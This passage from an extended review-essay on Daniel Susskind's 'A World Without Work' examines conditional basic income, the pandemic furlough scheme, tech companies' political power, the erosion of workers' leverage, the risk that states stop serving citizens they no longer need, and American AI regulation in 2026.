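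Proposals for a basic income with conditions predate Susskind's book. In the 1990s the British economist Tony Atkinson proposed a "participation income" for people who were working, looking for work, studying, caring for someone or doing approved voluntary work. People unable to do these things because of age, illness or disability would also receive it. Atkinson expected most people of working age to qualify by having a job or looking for one, which officials can check fairly easily. If there were too few jobs, many more people would have to qualify through care and voluntary work.

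Jurgen De Wispelaere and Lindsay Stirton pointed out how hard such a condition would be to administer. It means little if officials accept almost any activity on a claimant's word, but checking whether someone really spent Tuesday afternoon looking after an elderly neighbour is expensive for the state and intrusive for both neighbours. The Fabian Society's *Earning a basic income* proposes a narrower scheme in which people earn the payment through national service, with separate support for those too disabled to take part. This would avoid some of these problems because an organised programme can keep a register of who turned up, but it would leave out much of the informal care that Susskind wants to recognise.

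A CBI also needs a penalty for people who don't meet its conditions. *Reforming benefits* argues that benefit sanctions have largely failed to get people back to work and have pushed them deeper into poverty and ill health. Today a person who loses benefits can at least look for a job. Under structural technological unemployment there might be no job to find, so stopping the payment could leave someone with nothing. A humane government would be reluctant to do that, but if it never stopped the payment, its CBI would in practice be a UBI with extra administration. Susskind hasn't described a penalty that is mild enough to be bearable but serious enough to reassure taxpayers.

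Defenders of UBI also appeal to freedom. The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs argues that people are really free only if they have the means to live as they choose, and an income that depends on official approval doesn't provide that. He and Yannick Vanderborght also want the payment to go to rich and poor alike. The Wall Street Journal quotes their warning that grants aimed at the poor or jobless tend to create "a class of permanent welfare claimants". This objection is weaker against a CBI, which need not single out the poor. But a CBI would reduce people's freedom, and Susskind accepts this. When Carlsson-Szlezak suggested that doing what the community requires is quite different from volunteering, Susskind agreed that people would owe part of their spare time to the community and be free to use only the rest as they liked.

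### Work, meaning and leisure

A government could instead guarantee everyone a job, which would provide an income and settle the question of contribution. In *Work and meaning in the age of AI*, a Brookings Institution paper, Susskind (2023) argues that the choice between a job guarantee and a UBI depends on whether people need work to have a meaningful life. Daron Acemoglu thinks they do, and opposes relying on redistribution partly for that reason. Susskind finds the evidence much less clear. Only a quarter of adults in a survey of seventeen rich countries mentioned their job when asked what gave their life meaning, and almost 40 per cent of British people think their work makes no meaningful contribution to the world.

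Evidence on unemployment suggests that people do badly without work. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where the flax mill had closed and three-quarters of families had nobody in work. People borrowed fewer library books, dropped out of political parties and walked more slowly. Later studies find that losing a job makes people substantially less satisfied with life, even after allowing for the lost income. Susskind replies that these findings come from societies built around work, and that people might find meaning elsewhere if most adults had no job. This is plausible, since part of the harm may come from shame at being out of work when others aren't. But nobody has observed a modern society in which most adults live comfortably without work, so his reply raises doubt about whether the findings would apply there more than it justifies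 optimism.

Susskind expects the state to help people use the extra time. He told Fitch that governments would need "leisure policies" alongside their labour-market policies, and he calls a state that does this a "meaning-creating" state. Britain already has some haphazard leisure policies. It encourages children to learn to swim and ride a bike, keeps major museums free and can stop important works of art from leaving the country. Susskind would plan such policies more deliberately, and would like politicians to say more about what makes a life go well.

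Many liberals would object that the state should be neutral between different ideas of the good life. A strict version of this principle requires policy to help and hinder every way of life equally, which no government manages. A weaker version allows unequal effects as long as the government doesn't choose a policy because it thinks one way of life is better. A state pension, for instance, encourages leisure in old age, but its purpose is to give retired people an income. Susskind argues that a shortage of work will make even the weaker version impractical, because nobody can make a full case for a job guarantee or a UBI without saying whether work is better than leisure.

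He overstates this. A government might prefer a UBI because it is simpler to run than millions of public jobs, or because it lets people decide what to do. Neutrality is a more awkward problem for his own CBI, since someone has to decide that painting counts and playing video games doesn't. The best defence would be to reward activities for the good they do other people, without judging whether they improve the claimant's own life. That works well for care and teaching, but is less convincing for art that nobody else wants to see.

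### What the pandemic tested

In the preface to the paperback edition, written in September 2020, Susskind says the pandemic has "proven that there is no credible alternative" to the Big State. Work had disappeared almost overnight, and governments had begun replacing people's wages. At one point Britain's wage scheme covered 9.6 million people, over a third of the country's employees, and met up to four-fifths of their pay. *The Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme final evaluation* puts the eventual total at 11.7 million jobs and £70 billion.

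The episode does support part of his case. When wages stopped on a huge scale, only the state could replace them quickly, and politicians who had worried about public spending for a decade agreed to pay. But the scheme's design was almost the opposite of a basic income's. It paid employers to keep existing jobs open, in proportion to each person's previous earnings, up to £2,500 a month. It did not help people who had no job to begin with. The American government's payments of $1,200 were closer to a basic income, though Prabhakar notes that they too were neither regular nor universal. Britain's scheme closed on 30 September 2021 with 1.16 million jobs still on furlough, according to HMRC's *Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme statistics* (2021).

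Susskind's emergency basic income would have been a closer test, but one month of it would have cost nearly as much as the wage scheme did in a year and a half. Torsten Bell of the Resolution Foundation, a British think tank, called the idea "misguided" at the time. He argued that officials had no capacity to build a new system in a crisis and could help people faster through existing ones.

Britain also paid for its support largely with debt. The Independent reported a deficit of about £303 billion for 2020–21, or 14.5 per cent of national income. The previous peacetime record was 10 per cent, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *How did COVID affect government revenues, spending, borrowing and debt?* A government can borrow like that in an emergency because it expects people to return to work and pay taxes. If the work never came back, it would have to raise the money from capital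 every year, and the pandemic didn't test whether owners of capital would accept that. It didn't test the contribution problem either. The government had asked people to stay at home, so nobody could accuse furloughed workers of failing to do their share.

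## Who holds power when workers are needed less

The Big State would have to tax the owners of capital, and some of the largest are technology companies. In his paperback preface, Susskind notes that five of them at one point made up more than a fifth of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. He worries less about their wealth than about their political power, by which he means their effect on liberty, democracy and social justice. People feared the economic power of large companies in the twentieth century, and he expects them to fear political power more in the twenty-first.

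Susskind uses "politics" broadly, to mean how people live together in a society as well as what happens in parliaments. In an interview with King, in *The Best Books on the Future of Work*, he said that this threat was the subject of *Future Politics*, by his brother Jamie Susskind. That book argues that digital technologies exert power by limiting what people can do, watching them and controlling what they perceive.

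Susskind's example for liberty is a driverless car that can never break the speed limit or park on a double yellow line. Today a driver rushing someone to hospital can speed and explain it to the police afterwards. If software makes that impossible, the people who write it have decided how strictly everyone obeys the law. For democracy, he cites reports that the Russian government bought Facebook advertisements to influence the 2016 American presidential election. For social justice, he describes an automated soap dispenser that reportedly failed to detect black people's hands because its makers had trained it on data from white people's hands. The same flaw in software that screens job applicants or informs parole decisions could do serious harm.

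Only the Facebook example depends on the company being large. A small firm could sell a badly trained soap dispenser without anyone there wanting power over others. So Susskind is worried both about large companies and about any technology that takes over decisions people used to make. He connects this with employment by pointing out that the same machines that take over these decisions also displace workers. Driverless lorries, for example, might put some of America's several million truck drivers out of work and also change how the law applies on the road.

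Susskind found another example in the pandemic, when many countries allowed CCTV footage, phone location data and credit-card records to be collected and analysed on a huge scale to control the virus. He noticed that public debate about privacy had quietly disappeared. He accepted that the threat may have required this, but wanted society to scrutinise the companies' new power later and rein it in if necessary. The example involves governments as much as companies, since governments permitted the surveillance, and *Future Politics* predicted that power would become concentrated in both.

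### A regulator for political power

Competition authorities already investigate large companies, but Susskind thinks they have the wrong tools for judging political power. An economist can estimate whether a merger will raise prices, but can learn very little from the same methods about whether a company threatens democracy. Susskind also doubts that monopoly is always harmful. getAbstract reports his argument that a company as rich as Apple can afford to experiment and fail. A company could therefore keep its prices low, invent useful things and satisfy a competition authority while still having far too much political influence.

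Susskind proposes a separate body, which the book calls the Political Power Oversight Authority. According to Forbes' *Review Of 'A World Without Work' (Part 2)* (2021), it would "inspect particular companies and scrutinize their technologies" to find out whether they had too much political power or were abusing it. He told King that its staff should be very different from a competition authority's economists, with training in subjects such as moral philosophy or political science.

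Choosing a standard for this authority to apply would be hard, because people disagree about how much influence over public debate is too much, and philosophers have no agreed way to measure it. A government could also turn the authority against companies that publish its critics. Forbes lists the proposal among Susskind's borrowings from authoritarian systems and compares it with China's campaign against technology companies such as Ant Group and Didi. That comparison is unfair to an independent body that has to give reasons and defend them in court, though it would fit one that took orders from ministers.

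Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, has more faith in competition law. Regulators adopted their narrow focus on consumers only in the 1970s and 1980s, under the influence of the Chicago school of economics. In 1890, Senator John Sherman, the main author of the first federal antitrust law, compared control over the necessities of life to the power of a king. Carvalho wants regulators to return to Sherman's concern and measure how much of the economy one person or organisation controls, which market share may not show.

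In his example, an investor buys 51 per cent of a company worth $100 billion and has it buy 51 per cent of ten companies worth $10 billion each. Each of those then buys 51 per cent of ten companies worth $1 billion each. The investor now controls companies together worth $300 billion but is entitled to only about 30 per cent of their profits (51 per cent at the top, 26 per cent in the middle and 13 per cent at the bottom).

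Competition would help most where a company can threaten to withhold something people need, because they could buy it from someone else. It would help less with the soap dispenser, since rival firms may all train their products on similar data, or with the car, since rival firms may all program their cars to obey the law. Susskind is right that competition law isn't enough on its own, but he underestimates how much it could help.

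### What gives workers leverage

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith coined the term "countervailing power" for forces that check concentrated economic power, such as organised workers. Susskind told Fitch that if technology reduces the demand for labour, workers' power will fall too, and the state should strengthen it.

A strike works because it costs the employer money. Suppose a warehouse loses £100,000 each day it stands idle. If machines could keep nine-tenths of it running, a strike would cost only about £10,000 a day, and the employer could hold out much longer. Automation may strengthen a few workers for a while. If the machines depend on a dozen technicians, those technicians could shut down the whole warehouse, and each would have more leverage than any worker had before. But they would lose that leverage once machines could do their jobs too.

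People with scarce skills have leverage even if they never strike, because their employer has to worry that they will leave. That leverage also weakens as displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs. It can weaken without automation too. Bookforum's *Are Robots Coming to Take Our Jobs* points out that for workers with few options, it hardly matters whether the work goes to a robot or to a factory abroad. Carvalho argues that offshoring and attacks on union power over the past fifty years greatly reduced labour's share of income without causing mass unemployment. Workers could therefore lose much of their influence well before there was too little work.

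Susskind wants the state to ensure that the remaining jobs are good and to encourage "new forms of organized labor". Forbes calls this government-run trade unions, which goes further than the words it quotes. More seriously, a government can protect the right to strike but can't make a strike costly to an employer who no longer needs workers. Seats on company boards would give workers more durable power, because they could use the seats whether or not the company needed their labour. But workers would still depend on the state to enforce their rights.

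The power to stop work might pass to the companies that supply the machines. Carvalho warns that if a few AI companies controlled much of the world's cognitive labour, they could coerce a firm by denying it access, or launch the equivalent of a national strike against a country. This danger depends on advanced AI remaining expensive to develop. He thought it had become less likely in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. Anyone could download the model, and a supplier couldn't switch it off for customers who ran it on their own computers.

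### A state that needs its citizens less

Susskind relies on the state to make up for the power that workers lose, which assumes the state will keep acting in their interests. In a review of the book, Louis Caruana of the Pontifical Gregorian University complained that the Big State sounds close to an authoritarian one, and that Susskind "downplays the dangers". Susskind could reply that he doesn't want the state to plan production, but a government that pays most of people's income can have great power over them even if it doesn't.

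Kulveit and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gradual Disempowerment* why such a government might stop serving its citizens. They argue that states have looked after people partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Governments that wanted a productive economy and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights, whether or not they cared about public welfare. Officials and soldiers could also refuse orders. If machines did most of this work, governments would lose those reasons to serve people, even if nobody set out to take power from citizens.

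In the invented example used earlier to illustrate the Big State's taxes, taxes on wages supplied 9 of the government's 19.5 in revenue (46 per cent) before automation, but only 4.5 of 30 (15 per cent) afterwards, when the tax on capital was higher. Workers went from paying the government 9 to paying it 4.5 and receiving 10.5 to replace their lost wages. Kulveit and colleagues see this reversal as a danger of redistribution itself, because citizens lose economic leverage over the state and the state gains it over them. Susskind's conditions on a basic income would add to the state's leverage, since someone would have to decide who had met them.

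Carvalho makes a similar argument about the rich. European elites shared wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly to prevent riots and strikes, which threatened their safety and disrupted industry. If machines did the work, unrest would do the rich less harm, and he thinks they would have no incentive to support a basic income. Governments might also get better at suppressing protest. He cites research showing that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology, which has succeeded in quelling it. He presents the full scenario as a worst case, not a forecast.

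Countries that live on oil, which political scientists call rentier states, are the nearest thing to a test. Their governments need little tax from citizens, who then have less reason to take part in politics. The governments can also use the oil money to keep the army and social elites loyal. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) applies the comparison to governments that would depend on taxing AI. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, both high-income countries. Saudi Arabia is a more relevant warning for Susskind because many of its citizens live comfortably but can't vote their government out. A Big State could likewise share out income generously while giving people no say in how much they receive.

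The comparison is imperfect because oil states usually own the oil, whereas the Big State would have to collect much of its revenue from private companies. Carvalho expects AI companies to gain influence over government spending in return for the taxes they pay. Dialogue Review adds that the people and companies Susskind wants to tax are notoriously good at avoiding tax. A few large taxpayers, including the companies that Susskind's oversight authority is meant to restrain, might therefore end up with more power than the state.

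### Votes, institutions and ownership

Susskind rejects fatalism because people can vote. In the book's introduction he quotes Leontief's remark that farms might have turned out differently if horses "could have joined the Democratic party and voted". Susskind writes that people, unlike horses, have control over their collective fate. He thinks machines will inevitably take on more tasks, but he doesn't think technology dictates how society responds.

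Votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. Retired people can't threaten to strike, yet Carvalho treats abolishing Social Security, the American state pension, as politically impossible. But pensioners have allies, because most workers expect to retire one day. Elections might also lose their force if governments no longer depended on people's cooperation. A president who loses an election but refuses to leave needs officials, police and soldiers to cooperate. If machines did those jobs, someone would have to make sure the machines obeyed the law rather than the president.

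Norway offers a more hopeful example than Saudi Arabia. Susskind uses it as a precedent for his Citizens' Wealth Fund, but it also suggests that strong institutions can withstand a large income from oil. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered its oil in the late 1960s, and it remained one. But Norwegians still work and pay high taxes, so their government still depends on them. Nobody knows whether Norway's institutions would hold up as well if the government no longer needed its citizens' work and taxes.

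Carvalho suggests strengthening institutions by choosing some legislators and minor officials by lot, as ancient Athens did and as many countries still choose juries. Companies would find it hard to cultivate future legislators if nobody knew who they would be. People chosen by lot would have less expertise, but Carvalho thinks this will matter less once AI can supply it. That would make them dependent on AI instead. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely increasingly on AI to advise them and write laws, and legislators without experience would probably rely on it most.

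Susskind's wealth fund would spread the ownership of capital, though he presents it mainly as a way to share prosperity. The fund would protect people from the state better if they held the shares in their own names. A government that wanted to cut off their income would then have to confiscate property, which is harder to do quietly than changing the rules for a benefit. But people could sell their shares, and ownership might become concentrated again. Susskind would have the state manage the capital because he thinks most people lack the knowledge to do it themselves. This would prevent them from selling but give the state control of the capital as well as the income. Independent managers and a legal right to an equal dividend would reduce the risk of the state abusing that control.

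Such protections would be easier to win while governments and employers still need people. *Position* argues for taxing AI in advance for this reason, and Carvalho wants governments to act before new interests become entrenched. In Susskind's order of events, education comes first and the larger Big State follows when education stops working. By then, workers may have lost the leverage to demand protection.

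### American regulation in 2026

In June 2026 the American government showed that it could still overrule the largest AI companies. President Trump had just signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models. Just Security argued that the courts would frustrate any attempt to impose mandatory licensing without a law. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a few organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't want this to become the long-term default.

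These measures had little to do with political power in Susskind's sense. The executive order dealt with cybersecurity, as the Brennan Center (2026) explains, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attributes the action against Anthropic to security fears. The government was controlling products it considered dangerous, not investigating whether their makers had too much influence over elections or treated people unjustly.

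The administration did gain power over the companies, though, with few public rules about how to use it. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described case-by-case interventions. The Center for American Progress (2026) wrote in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration reportedly finished its framework in August but declined to publish it. This gives some support to those who fear the state as much as the companies.

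People in other countries had even less control. The Brennan Center describes the action against Anthropic as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, so a government they couldn't vote for decided what they could use. This resembles the national strike that Carvalho feared, except that a government, not a company, imposed it. Two months earlier, the economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato had warned in Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) that Europe leads in regulating digital markets but depends on foreign suppliers for AI.

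By December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for a federal AI regulator, but none had become law. Transformer's *The Strongest AI Bills Yet* (2026) reports that each would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which comes closest to the inspections Susskind wants. But these proposals are mainly about safety, and a model could pass a test for dangerous abilities even if its owner used it to favour one candidate in an election.

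All three would also put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which had forced Anthropic to withdraw its models. Clear rules might make the department's decisions more predictable, but a government body is poorly placed to check the government's power. Fortunato doubts that either side wants a stronger check, because large technology companies and populist politicians tend to see independent regulators and courts as obstacles.
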